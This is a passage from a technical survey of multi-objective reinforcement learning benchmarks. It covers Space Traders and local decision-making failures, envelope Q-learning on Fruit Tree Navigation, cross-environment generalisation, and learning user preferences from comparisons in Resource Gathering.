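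Vamplew and colleagues trace the problem to a 2007 report on planning by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati. In the report's example, the first move costs 1 and leads to branch one with probability 0.2 or branch two with probability 0.8. The goal is the lowest average cost with at least a 60% chance of success.

| Branch | Plan | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (20%) | Careful | 50 | 100% |
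| One (20%) | Cheap | 10 | 50% |
| Two (80%) | Careful | 30 | 75% |
| Two (80%) | Cheap | 0 | 0% |

A planner that applies the 60% test to each branch separately picks the careful plan on both, for an average penalty of 35 and an 80% chance of success. Using the lower-penalty plan on branch one reduces the average penalty to 27 and still succeeds 70% of the time. The lower-penalty plan fails the test on its own, but the planner rarely uses it.

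If the two probabilities are swapped, using the faster plan on branch one and the careful plan on branch two succeeds only 55% of the time, so the planner must use the careful plan on branch one. The only change to branch one is how often the planner reaches it. Q-learning assumes that the current state contains enough information to choose an action, but here it doesn't.

The failure comes from the combination of a non-linear utility function, random moves between states, and a user who cares about average results. If the utility function were a weighted sum of the rewards, the best action on one branch wouldn't depend on the other branches.

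### What changes when every mission counts

So far the user has applied the 88% limit to the average result, an approach called scalarised expected return (SER). Under expected scalarised return (ESR), the user applies the utility function to each mission and then averages the utilities. A single mission scores either 0 or 1 for success, so every failed mission falls below the limit. Vamplew and colleagues give a failed mission a utility of minus infinity, so even a small chance of failure makes the average minus infinity. The only acceptable policy is to take the indirect route both ways, which scores (1, −22). It takes 7.5 time units longer on average than the best policy under SER.

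Local decisions are not a problem under ESR, but Vamplew and colleagues consider it a poor fit for this user because a success rate is measured over many missions. They recommend ESR when only one result matters, such as for a patient who will undergo a treatment once. Limits on average harm in language model training raise the same question of whether the user cares about the average or single results.

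Replacing minus infinity with a finite penalty doesn't bring back the best SER policy. Suppose each failed mission costs the user as much as K extra units of time. The average score is then

−(average time) − K × (chance of failure)

Giving each failure a fixed penalty K makes the objective a weighted sum. Among deterministic policies, the best choice is then to teleport both ways if K is below about 67, to teleport out and return indirectly if K is between 67 and 90, and to fly indirectly both ways if K is above 90. Flying directly out and indirectly back is never best for this objective, but it suits a user who instead limits the failure rate across many missions.

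The 2021 paper also has a task in which ESR is less extreme. The first move gives a reward of 1 or 3 on the first objective, with equal probability, and the user wants a total of at least 4.4 on that objective. The agent then chooses among five actions that trade the first objective against the second. Under ESR, it takes the action with the highest reward on the second objective if it received a 3, and the only action that still reaches 4.4 if it received a 1. Every episode therefore reaches the threshold, and the average return is (4.6, 5).

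The best deterministic policy under SER always takes an action with reward (2.5, 6), for an average total of (4.5, 6). This policy gets more reward on the second objective, but half of the episodes total only 3.5 on the first. To learn it, the agent must add up the average reward of each past action instead of the reward it received, so that a lucky or unlucky start doesn't change its choice. The agent learned the policy in 19 of 20 test runs. Vamplew and colleagues applied this version of Q-learning to Space Traders, where it still fails.

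### Mixing two policies

As in Deep Sea Treasure, a mixture policy can beat the best deterministic policy on average. If the trader teleports out and returns indirectly in 65% of missions, and flies indirectly both ways in the other 35%, its average return is (0.9025, −13.225), which is better on both objectives than the deterministic policy's (0.9, −14.5). A split close to 80% and 20% would reduce the average time to about 11.2, with a success rate just above the limit.

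The results of single missions vary much more under the mixture than under the deterministic policy. With the 65% split, about 55% of missions succeed in 10 units of time, 35% succeed in 22, and nearly 10% fail at once. Under the deterministic policy, 90% succeed in 16 units and 10% fail after 1. A customer waiting for one delivery may prefer the deterministic policy because its delivery time is more predictable.

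Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a fishing company that needs a good average catch to maintain its cash flow, but very large catches cause storage problems and very small ones disappoint customers. The researchers propose a compromise between the two criteria by maximising SER while limiting how much results vary between episodes. A simple version is to maximise SER using only deterministic policies, which Q-learning fails to do in Space Traders.

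### Two faults, and attempts to repair them

The 2020 paper predicted the failure by reasoning alone. When the researchers ran the algorithm for their 2021 paper, 12 of 20 runs ended with the predicted dominated policy and one found the best policy. The other seven ended with different policies, which suggested another fault. Kewen Ding investigated both faults in an honours thesis, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making in multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Ding, 2022), and developed the work into a journal article, *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025).

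The additional fault is noise in the estimates. The learning rate was 0.01, so each new result moved an estimate 1% of the way toward that result. At that rate, the estimated success of a route that works 90% of the time fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The threshold is only 0.02 below the true value, so ordinary bad luck can make the direct route appear to fail the test. In one run from 2021, this happened after about 13,500 of 20,000 episodes. The agent was exploring very little by then, so it rarely tried the direct route again and never corrected the estimate. It ended up choosing the indirect route both ways.

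Such errors matter more with a threshold than with a weighted sum. Ding and colleagues point out that when a small error leads an ordinary agent to the wrong action, the loss is at most the size of the error. With a threshold, an error of 0.03 is enough to make teleporting home look acceptable, and the resulting policy misses the user's requirement.

Lowering the learning rate steadily to zero during training removes most of the noise, but the standard method still doesn't find the best policy. Ding and colleagues ran it 20 times with a constant learning rate and 20 times with a falling one. With the constant rate, 13 runs ended with the dominated policy, four with the indirect route both ways, two with a policy below the threshold and one with the best policy. With the falling rate, all 20 ended with the dominated policy.

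They then tried three changes. The simplest was to give a reward of −1 on the success objective whenever a flight fails, and to move the threshold to 0.76 to match the new range of −1 to 1. The direct route out now has an average immediate reward of −0.1 for success. At the second planet, the agent adds this figure to the expected reward for each route home. The total is 0.7 for the direct route, which is below the threshold, and 0.9 for the indirect route, so the agent correctly returns by the indirect route.

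This works only because the penalty arrives with the risky action. The researchers built a variant in which an extra state delays the penalty by a step. The agent then again reaches the second planet with a total of 0 and makes the original mistake.

Another change gave the agent statistics about all its missions. The algorithm, MOSS (multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning), estimates how often the agent visits each state and what it earns in episodes that miss that state. It scores an action by

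U(a) = p × (return if the agent visits the state and takes a) + (1 − p) × (return in other episodes)

where p is the chance of visiting the state. After a direct flight out, p is 0.9 at the second planet, so returning directly gives a success rate of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the agent rejects it.

MOSS failed when the researchers swapped the times of the outward and return flights, which makes the indirect route out and the direct route back the best policy. The agent still occasionally tries risky outward routes to learn, and the failures count towards p. Once p drops below 0.978, a direct return appears to miss the threshold even if the outward route the agent currently rates highest is perfectly safe. Ding's thesis also tested a two-phase version that gathers its statistics separately, using only the policy the agent currently rates highest, but this did not solve the problem.

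The last change removed local decisions. The agent chose one of the nine complete policies at the start of each mission and followed it to the end.

The table shows how many of 20 runs found the best policy. Some of the constant-rate counts come from an earlier preprint of the article, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024).

| Method | Version of the task | Falling rate | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
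| Standard | Original | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty for failure | Original | 20 | 10 |
| Penalty for failure | Extra state | 0 | 0 |
| MOSS | Original | 20 | 15 |
| MOSS | Swapped times | 0 | 0 |
| Complete policies | Original | 20 | 14 |
| Complete policies | Swapped times | 19 | 13 |
| Complete policies | Extra state | 20 | 10 |

The rows for complete policies show the effect of noise alone, because an agent that commits to a whole policy makes no local decisions. On the original task with a constant rate, 6 of 20 such runs failed. In one run, a few lucky missions temporarily raised the estimate for flying directly both ways above 0.88, although its true success rate is 0.81.

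Choosing among complete policies is impractical for larger tasks. With three actions available in each state, two states give nine policies and ten states give 59,049. In Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine chooses among four moves in each of 51 squares, which gives 4⁵¹ policies, or about 5 × 10³⁰.

The failures in the table are stronger evidence than the successes. One small counterexample shows that a method doesn't work in general, but 20 successes on a task with two decisions are only weak evidence that it works on larger tasks. The threshold is unusually close to the true success rates, so noise may matter less on other tasks. Ding and colleagues expect the noise to be worse with neural networks, which add their own errors. They ask for larger benchmarks with random moves, since the lack of these may explain why earlier researchers missed the problem.

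### Other remedies and their costs

Policy search adjusts the parameters of a whole policy to raise its score, so it doesn't rely on separate decisions in each state. Vamplew and colleagues objected in 2020 that it naturally produces stochastic policies, with the same variation between episodes as a mixture. Ding and colleagues are more hopeful, citing a 2024 study by Röpke and colleagues in which such methods usually settled on nearly deterministic policies without being forced to.

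Multi-policy methods, such as Pareto Q-learning, would find (0.9, −14.5), but the agent must then work out which actions lead to it. Subtracting each reward from the target works in Deep Sea Treasure but not in Space Traders. A successful direct flight out gives a reward of (0, −6), so the remaining target is (0.9, −8.5), which matches no route home. The closest match, the direct route at (0.9, −7.9), is the wrong choice. These methods are also hard to combine with neural networks, because the number of vectors to store varies from state to state.

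Model-based methods use the probabilities of moving between states to plan across every branch. Bryce and colleagues proposed one such search algorithm, but it must be given the probabilities in advance and works only when the number of states is manageable. Vamplew and colleagues suggested in 2020 that an agent could learn the probabilities first, but they knew of no one who had tried this with Bryce's algorithm.

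K-learning, which Vincent proposed in 2024, is closer to ordinary Q-learning but bases each choice on everything that has happened in the episode. According to Ding and colleagues, it finds the best policy for Space Traders in most runs. The memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states, so it too is limited to small tasks.

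## Fruit Tree Navigation: one agent for many weightings

Space Traders has one user with one requirement. Other systems must serve many users who want different trade-offs, and training a separate agent for each takes a lot of computation. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) trained one agent that takes the user's weights on the rewards as an input. They designed Fruit Tree Navigation to test how many trade-offs such an agent can learn and distinguish.

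### The tree and its fruit

The agent starts at the root of a binary tree and goes left or right at each branching point until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf holds a fruit, and the reward vector lists the fruit's protein, carbohydrates, fats, vitamins, minerals and water. All six rewards are zero at every earlier step. The agent observes only its row in the tree and its position within the row.

A tree of depth d has 2ᵈ leaves. Yang and colleagues used depths of 5, 6 and 7, which give 32, 64 and 128 leaves. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same depths and notes that the task gets harder as the tree grows, because the agent must find and remember a separate path to every leaf.

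To create a fruit, Yang and colleagues draw a list v of six random numbers from a normal distribution, drop the minus signs and divide by the length of the list:

r = |v| / ‖v‖

Every fruit's nutrient vector therefore has length 1. Among vectors of equal length, a weighted sum is highest for the one that points in the same direction as the weights, so each fruit is best for a user whose weights are proportional to its nutrients. For example, with two nutrients, the fruit (0.6, 0.8) is best for a user with weights of 3/7 and 4/7. It scores 0.714 for that user, compared with 0.686 for (0.8, 0.6) and 0.429 for (1, 0). Weighted sums can therefore select every outcome, unlike in Deep Sea Treasure.

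### One network for every user

The agent is a neural network with eight inputs, two for its position and six for the weights the user gives the nutrients. Its twelve outputs predict how much of each of the six nutrients the agent will eventually collect if it goes left and if it goes right. The agent multiplies each set of predictions by the weights, adds up the results and takes the move with the higher total. A new user only has to supply new weights. Researchers have since applied this approach to language models.

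The network is much larger than the problem requires. The layer sizes that Yang and colleagues report give it about 300,000 parameters, while listing every fruit on a 64-leaf tree takes only 384 numbers. The task tests whether a network can hold many policies at once, not whether it is an efficient way to find fruit.

Abels and colleagues had already trained a network that takes weights as an input. Yang and colleagues call this earlier method the scalarised algorithm and compare their own method with it. Their version of that algorithm predicts one weighted score for each move instead of six nutrients.

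### How envelope Q-learning works

At the start of each training episode, the agent draws weights at random. It usually takes the move with the higher weighted score but sometimes moves at random to explore. After each step, it stores the state, the move, the reward vector and the next state.

The agent learns by pairing every step in a batch of stored steps with every weighting in a batch of new ones. It can do this because the weights affect only the agent's choices. A fruit has the same nutrients whichever user the agent was serving, so a trip to a protein-rich leaf also provides accurate information for a user who wants water. Yang and colleagues adapted this idea from hindsight experience replay, a method for training agents with many possible goals.

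For each pair, the agent computes a target that its prediction should move towards. If the step ended at a leaf, the target is the fruit's reward vector. Otherwise, the target is

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*)

where r is the reward vector for the step, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and Q is the network's predicted return vector. The action a\* and the weighting w\* are the pair (a, w′) that maximises

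w · Q(s′, a, w′)

where w is the weighting that the agent is currently learning about. The scalarised algorithm searches over actions but always uses the prediction for w itself. Envelope Q-learning also searches over the other weightings in the batch, so it can borrow a good route that it learned for a different user.

Suppose a tree has two nutrients and the agent is updating its prediction for a user with weights (0.7, 0.3). At the next branching point, its best prediction for this user is (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.5. The agent has already learned a route for another user, with weights (0.3, 0.7), from the same point to a fruit with nutrient values (0.8, 0.6). That fruit scores 0.74 for the first user. The scalarised algorithm would set a target of 0.5, while envelope Q-learning uses (0.8, 0.6) and improves the first user's prediction without another trip down the tree.

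This only works if the agent predicts each nutrient separately, because the fruit's score of 0.66 for the second user is not enough to calculate its score for the first.

Training then adjusts the network's predictions to bring them closer to the targets. Yang and colleagues measure the distance in two ways. The squared error across all six nutrients is hard to minimise, because the best fruit changes abruptly as the weights change. The error in the weighted score is smoother, but many wrong predictions of the nutrients give the right score. Training starts with the first measure and gradually shifts to the second.

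Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update leads to the correct weighted score for every weighting if the discount factor γ is below 1. Each update multiplies the largest error in the scores by γ or less. The proof doesn't cover a neural network that learns from samples, which makes some error at every update. They show that if that error never exceeds ε, the final error is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100 times ε when γ is 0.99.

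### How many leaves the agents found

Yang and colleagues trained each algorithm for 5,000 episodes and repeated the experiment five times. Their coverage ratio combines the share of the agent's outcomes that belong to the convex coverage set with the share of that set that the agent finds. Every leaf belongs to the set, so the first share is always 1 and the ratio can be converted into the number of leaves found. Adaptation error is the average gap between the agent's score and the best possible score for randomly chosen weights, as a percentage of the best score.

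The table gives the results for the tree with 64 leaves. MOFQI is an older method that uses a large linear model instead of a neural network.

| Algorithm | Coverage ratio | Leaves found | Adaptation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOFQI | 0.197 | 7 | 17.6% |
| Scalarised | 0.914 | about 54 | 1.6% |
| Envelope | 0.987 | about 62 | 0.6% |

With 32 leaves, the envelope agent found every leaf whenever it used at least four weightings per update, and the scalarised agent found all or nearly all. Both did worse with 128 leaves. The training budget stayed the same, so the number of episodes per leaf fell from about 156 to 39.

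An agent that can reach every leaf can still choose the wrong one for a user. On the smallest tree, the envelope agent reached all 32 leaves, but its scores were about 1% below the best possible.

The experiment doesn't show how much the search over weightings helps. With only one weighting per update, there were no others to search, so both algorithms should have chosen their targets the same way. Yet on the 64-leaf tree, the envelope agent found about 55 leaves and the scalarised agent about 29. Something else must explain that gap, and the most obvious candidate is that the envelope agent predicts six nutrients instead of one score. With 128 weightings per update, the envelope agent found about 63 leaves and the scalarised agent about 55.

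The envelope method also did better in a restaurant-booking dialogue system, where users could prefer success or brevity, and on the video game Super Mario Bros. It averaged 321 on the game, compared with 163 for the scalarised method, but scores varied widely between runs.

### Recovering hidden weights from a score

Sometimes a user's weights are unknown and the agent receives only one score after each episode. Yang and colleagues tested whether a trained agent could work out the weights from these scores. They kept the network fixed and searched for the input weights that produced the highest average score. The search started from a guess at the average weights, tried random variations around it and moved towards those that scored well.

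In each test on the 64-leaf tree, the hidden score counted only one nutrient. After 15 episodes, the search assigned that nutrient a weight of 0.96 when it was protein, 0.95 when it was fats, 0.91 when it was carbohydrates, and 0.75 when it was vitamins or minerals.

Such a search can only narrow the weights to a range, because every weighting that leads the agent to the same leaf earns the same score. Any weighting in that range produces the right behaviour on the same tree, but on a tree with different fruit, two of them might lead to different leaves.

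The results for Super Mario Bros. were weaker. The game has five objectives. Only one counted in each test, and the search had 100 episodes to identify it. The correct objective received the largest weight in only three of five tests, although Yang and colleagues describe the recovered weights as well aligned with the hidden ones. When only defeating enemies counted, the search gave enemies a weight of 0.23 and coins 0.39.

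The method also needs a source of scores. A person may find it hard to score outcomes consistently. The Resource Gathering task uses comparisons instead.

### Trade-offs that no weighting selects

An agent that maximises a weighted sum can learn, at best, one policy for each weighting. This limit doesn't show up in Fruit Tree Navigation because the task is designed so that every leaf is the best choice under some weighting. The balanced outcome (0.4, 0.4) from the earlier three-outcome example could not appear on a two-nutrient version of this tree, because every leaf's reward vector must have length 1 and this one has length 0.57.

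Yang and colleagues also tested their agent on Deep Sea Treasure, but chose treasure values that make the front convex. The envelope agent had a coverage ratio of 0.994 and the scalarised agent 0.989. With the original values, a perfect envelope agent would find only two of the ten treasures. Its coverage ratio would still be 1, because the ratio is measured only against the convex coverage set.

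The limit comes from the weighted sum, not from giving the network weights as an input. *GraphAllocBench* trains an agent that also takes weights as an input but maximises a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule. It reports that this rule worked better than others on fronts with deep dips, but still had trouble when the front was also broken into separate pieces.

### Rankings on other tasks

An algorithm's rank on one toy task is a poor guide to its rank on another. Felten and colleagues made it easier to compare algorithms across tasks by creating MORL-Baselines, a companion library to MO-Gymnasium that contains more than ten algorithms. They ran each algorithm ten times on each environment in their tests.

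On Deep Sea Treasure, Pareto Q-learning and GPI-LS both found the true Pareto front. GPI-LS chooses which weights to train on next and combines the policies it has already learned. It optimises only weighted sums of the rewards, so it could find the whole front only because the front is convex in this version of the task.

GPI-PD, which extends GPI-LS with a learned model of the environment, was the best algorithm by every measure on Minecart, a mining task. Envelope Q-learning also did worse than Pareto Conditioned Networks, which take a desired return vector as an input instead of weights. This was surprising because their designers built Pareto Conditioned Networks for tasks without randomness.

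The ranking can also depend on the measure. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the two GPI methods had the highest hypervolume and expected utility, but PGMORL and CAPQL found fronts with smaller gaps between neighbouring points. PGMORL needed far more training steps than the GPI methods, but each step was fast, so on a hopping robot it compared better when the researchers measured training in minutes instead of steps.

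Felten and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of their software. They did not tune the algorithms exhaustively, so some of the differences may come from the settings rather than the algorithms.

### Changing the objectives and the size

*GraphAllocBench* allows a more controlled comparison because researchers can change each objective's formula while keeping the rest of the task the same. The agent manages a city that divides resources such as water and labour among demands such as food banks. At each step, it can add or remove one unit of production.

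The researchers compared their own algorithm, PCPL-PPO, with three existing ones. All four take weights as an input, and each was run five times on each of 16 problems. The researchers tuned the existing algorithms separately for each problem. The table shows the share of the ideal hypervolume that each algorithm achieved on five of the problems.

| Problem | Envelope | PD-MORL | Pareto Set Learning | PCPL-PPO |
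|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: two demands, smooth convex front | 0.889 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 1c: two demands, sparse rewards, non-convex front | 0.065 | 0.136 | 0.211 | 0.282 |
| 2a: five demands, two objectives | 0.235 | 0.290 | 0.873 | 0.992 |
| 4a: five demands, five objectives | 0.399 | 0.621 | 0.994 | 0.835 |
| 5d: randomly generated | 0.692 | 0.484 | 0.658 | 0.516 |

Problems 0 and 1c have the same number of demands and objectives, but their different formulas reduced Envelope's score from 0.889 on problem 0 to 0.065 on problem 1c. All five of its runs on problem 1c had the same score to three decimal places, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. Weighted sums may be part of the cause, but the other algorithms also did badly on this problem, and its rewards are sparse.

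Pareto Set Learning had the highest hypervolume on 10 of the 16 problems, PCPL-PPO on five and Envelope on one, problem 5d. Envelope's lead on 5d was smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers warn that their per-problem rankings show trends, not statistically reliable differences.

They also measured whether the agents followed the weights, using an ordering score that checks whether an agent obtains more of an objective as that objective's weight increases. On a problem with 100 demands and 100 resources, they compared two kinds of network within PCPL-PPO. A graph network, which represents the links between demands and resources directly, achieved about four times the hypervolume of a standard network. But its ordering score was lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.86. A developer who looked only at hypervolume would choose the network that responds less reliably to users.

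Adding objectives does not always make a task harder. When each objective depended on its own demand and always increased with production, PCPL-PPO performed about as well with 20 objectives as with five.

### Changing the environment

The studies so far tested each agent on the environment it had trained on. An agent trained on one fruit tree would have no way to find the right fruit on another, because it observes only its position. In *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) tested whether agents can learn to handle many versions of a task. They changed the environment after every training episode, for example by altering gravity, friction, the robot's weight or the layout of a maze. They tested eight multi-objective algorithms on six tasks, with five runs each.

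To compute their score, the researchers rescale each objective to the range of the best known front, then divide the agent's hypervolume by that front's. A score of 1 means the agent matches that front, which they can estimate by training specialist agents on each environment separately. The table gives the average of the middle half of the results for the best algorithm on each task. The researchers tested two versions of MORL/D, which trains a population of policies.

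| Task | Best algorithm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | GPI-LS | 0.66 |
| Hopping robot | MORL/D, adaptive weights | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | MORL/D | 0.41 |
| Maze with lava | MORL/D | 0.37 |
| Running robot | MORL/D, adaptive weights | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | GPI-LS | 0.07 |

GPI-LS beat MORL/D on the lunar lander but lost to it in the maze, so the ranking changed between tasks even though the same researchers ran both tests with the same method. The Super Mario result is weaker evidence because the researchers left out MORL/D, which needed too much memory for that test. Envelope Q-learning, which only handles discrete actions, did not come first on any task.

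Even the best general agents fell well short of the specialists. In one maze, a specialist took efficient routes under three different weightings, while the best general agent wandered and often reached the goals by chance. Teoh and colleagues also kept one Super Mario stage out of training, although it looked similar to three stages the agents had seen. The agents scored close to zero on it, which suggests they had memorised sequences of moves.

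The best weights for a fixed goal can also change with the environment. The hopping robot's usual single reward combines forward speed, energy use and staying upright. On normal ground, the MORL/D agent earned the most of this reward with a weight of 0.84 on forward speed. On slippery ground the best weight was 0.52, because leaning forward made the robot slip. It was 0.30 when the robot also had unevenly distributed mass and looser joints.

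Several multi-objective agents earned more of this single reward than an agent trained on it directly. For each environment, Teoh and colleagues counted only the best result from many weightings. They gave the single-reward agent as many attempts, but it had learned only one behaviour to repeat. A user would get the same benefit only by trying different weights in each new environment.

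## Resource Gathering: learning the trade-off from comparisons

The Fruit Tree agent needs a user's weights before it can act, but many users don't know their weights. In Resource Gathering, an agent fetches gold and a gem while avoiding two enemies, and a user would have to decide how many pieces of gold justify risking the agent. Preference elicitation means learning a user's utility function from their answers, comparisons or demonstrations. Researchers mostly ask users which of two outcomes they prefer.

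### Gold, a gem and two enemies

Barrett and Narayanan (2008) designed the task in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* to demonstrate an algorithm that finds a best policy for every weighting at once. The agent starts at a home base on a small grid and moves one square at a time. It can carry both resources together, but it earns a reward only when it brings them home. Two squares contain enemies. Each time the agent steps on one of these squares, it has a 10% chance of being attacked and sent home with nothing.

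The reward vector has three numbers, one for attacks and one for each resource. An attack gives (−1, 0, 0) and bringing home both resources gives (0, 1, 1). The discount factor is 0.9, so each extra step reduces a resource's value by a tenth, and a shortcut through an enemy square may be worth the risk.

Barrett and Narayanan found six policies that are each best for some set of non-negative weights. Two fetch both resources, crossing one or both enemy squares. Three fetch only the first resource, crossing an enemy square twice, once or not at all. The last fetches only the second resource and avoids the enemies. In the current public version, MO-Gymnasium's *Resource-Gathering*, an attack kills the agent, and the episode ends when the agent dies or returns home.

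### How one answer narrows the weights

In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue that numbers are an unnatural way to express preferences. Few people could say that they like a film "0.4 much", and their scores may change with their mood or the weather. People can more easily say which of two films is better, and their comparisons tend to be more consistent over time.

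Suppose there are two objectives, with weights w and 1 − w, and a user prefers (0.8, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6). If the user's utility function is a weighted sum, then

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w)

This simplifies to w > 3/7, or about 0.43. If the user also prefers (0.7, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), then w must be below 2/3.

The agent can stop asking when all the remaining weights lead to the same choice. If the available outcomes are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1), the balanced one is best when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. The two answers have already ruled out (0, 1), so the agent only needs to ask whether the user prefers (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.6).

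The same reasoning works with three objectives. Suppose a Resource Gathering user must choose between a safe trip for the gem alone, which returns (0, 0, 1), and a trip for both resources that crosses two enemy squares. The agent survives the riskier trip with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the average return without discounting is (−0.19, 0.81, 0.81). If the three weights add up to 1, the riskier trip scores higher exactly when the weight on gold is above 0.19. A user might know which trip to choose without being able to state that weight.

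Barrett and Narayanan suggest that an agent could also learn a person's weights by watching them perform the task. Each action is consistent with only some weights, so the person's weights must be among those consistent with every action. This assumes that the person always acts optimally.

### Allowing for mistaken answers

If the agent treats every answer as certain, one mistake can permanently rule out the correct weights. Many methods therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a user with weights w prefers outcome A to outcome B:

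P(A over B) = exp(w · A) / (exp(w · A) + exp(w · B))

w · A is the weighted sum for A. The probability is one half when the two outcomes score the same, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. After each answer, the agent multiplies its belief in each weighting by the probability that a user with that weighting would have given that answer.

Suppose the outcomes are (8, 3) and (4, 6), ten times as large as before. A user with w = 0.8 picks the first with probability 0.93, and a user with w = 0.2 picks it with probability 0.17. If the agent starts out considering these two weights equally likely, then after the user picks (8, 3) it considers 0.8 about 5.5 times as likely as 0.2. It hasn't ruled out 0.2, so later answers can still correct a mistake.

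The scale of the rewards determines how much the agent learns from one answer. With the original outcomes of (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the same answer makes a weight of 0.8 only 1.2 times as likely as a weight of 0.2. With outcomes a hundred times as large, the same answer all but rules out the weight of 0.2.

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations, then uses comparisons to learn how to weight these rewards. It divides each learned reward by the average return of an agent trained to imitate that expert, so that the answer to a single comparison doesn't rule out too many possible weights.

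### Choosing the next question

A question is useful only if the agent can't already predict the answer. For each pair of outcomes, MORAL estimates how much of the agent's current belief each possible answer would rule out, and uses the smaller amount as the pair's score. It then chooses the pair with the highest score for the next question. This favours pairs where the agent assigns both answers about equal probability. However, two identical outcomes also get the highest possible score, even though comparing them would reveal nothing.

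MORAL chooses its questions from random pairs of episodes from the agent's own training, since checking every possible pair would take too long. It therefore can't ask about behaviour the agent hasn't tried. Choosing the questions still helped. With chosen questions, the agent's behaviour matched the user's preferences more closely as the number of questions increased, whereas with random questions the match was worse after 50 questions than after 25.

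An agent can also decide when to ask the user for a comparison. Interactive Thompson sampling, an algorithm from 2017, does this in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions with uncertain rewards. *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models* (Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) explains that the agent draws two random guesses about the rewards and the user's weights from its current beliefs. It asks the user to compare two actions when the guesses lead to different best actions. This should happen less often as the agent learns, so it asks fewer questions over time.

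In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues gave their agent one fixed budget for asking questions and another for trying actions. The agent planned when to use each, and was significantly more likely to find the best policy than agents that asked questions at fixed intervals.

### Learning the rewards from comparisons

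The methods above learn a user's weights. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) instead assumes the weights are known and learns the reward vector from comparisons, because designers may find it hard to write a good reward function for every objective.

For each question, a teacher sees two short segments of behaviour and a set of weights, then picks the segment that is better under those weights or calls it a tie. Suppose the segments have true returns of (8, 3) and (4, 6), which the learner can't see. The teacher prefers the first segment under weights of (0.5, 0.5) and the second under weights of (0.4, 0.6). The learner can use the weights at which the preference switches to estimate how large the gap between the segments is on one objective compared with the other.

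A neural network predicts a reward vector for each action in each state. The learner adds up these predictions over each segment, applies the weights and uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict the teacher's answer. Training adjusts the network to raise the predicted probability of the teacher's actual answers.

An envelope Q-learning agent, the type used in Fruit Tree Navigation, trains on the predicted rewards. The learner collects more answers during training and, after each update to the network, recalculates the rewards for every step the agent has stored.

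A program answered the comparison questions in place of people. It calculated each segment's true return, applied the weights and picked the segment with the higher score. Each round had 3,000 questions, covering 300 pairs of segments under 10 weightings. In a one-minute test by Zintgraf and colleagues, people answered about 15 comparisons. At that rate, one round would take a person more than three hours.

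People might also find these questions harder than ordinary comparisons, because they would have to judge each pair by numerical weights instead of their own preferences. The finished agent needs weights as input, so the method replaces writing reward functions but doesn't identify the trade-off a user wants.

Mu and colleagues compared their agent, which used learned rewards, with an envelope agent trained on the true rewards, using five runs of each. The two had similar expected utility on Deep Sea Treasure and Fruit Tree Navigation, but the agent with learned rewards had a higher hypervolume on Fruit Tree Navigation. On Resource Gathering, the agent with learned rewards had close to the best possible expected utility but a weaker hypervolume. Mu and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were inaccurate in unusual cases, because this task's returns are sparse and each is 0, 1 or −1.

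They also prove that comparisons made under one objective at a time can identify any Pareto front, including one that curves inwards, but the procedure in the proof compares every pair of policies, which is impractical even for Deep Sea Treasure. The agent they tested maximises weighted sums, so it can't find every Pareto front.

### How learned rewards can beat the true ones

The higher hypervolume on Fruit Tree Navigation is possible because an agent trained on the true rewards doesn't always find the whole Pareto front. For example, Yang and colleagues' envelope agent missed about two of the 64 leaves on their middle-sized tree. Another agent can score higher by missing fewer leaves, though it can't beat the true front. The teacher's answers came from the true rewards, so they contained no extra information about what users value.

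Learned rewards may also be easier to train on. The true reward in Fruit Tree Navigation arrives only at the leaf, but the comparisons cover whole trips and depend only on the total reward. The network could therefore assign some reward to the early turns that lead to a good fruit, which would help the agent learn sooner. Mu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A small improvement in the set of policies can also affect hypervolume much more than expected utility. Suppose an agent has found two fruits with nutrients (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Measured from (0, 0), their hypervolume is 0.60, and their expected utility is 0.75 if all weights are equally likely. Adding a fruit with nutrients (0.707, 0.707) raises hypervolume by about 2% but expected utility by only 0.03%. Two agents can therefore have almost the same expected utility but different hypervolumes.

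The agent with learned rewards also had higher expected utility on a simulated energy store, and it did better on both measures in a highway driving task. Mu and colleagues suggest that the driving agent with the true rewards first learned to go too fast and then had to recover from its collisions. If so, the driving result reflects a difference in training and is not evidence that the learned rewards describe good driving better than the true ones.

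### How many questions, and who answered them

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated users. GUTS (Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling) is a successor to interactive Thompson sampling.

| Method | Utility function | Questions | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Thompson sampling | Weighted sum | Asked when two guesses disagree | Simulated users |
| GUTS | Any smooth increasing function | Asked when two guesses disagree | Simulated users |
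| Ordered preference elicitation | Any smooth increasing function | 8 to 22 with traffic experts | Simulated users, crowd workers and two experts |
| MORAL | Weighted sum | 25 | Simulated users |
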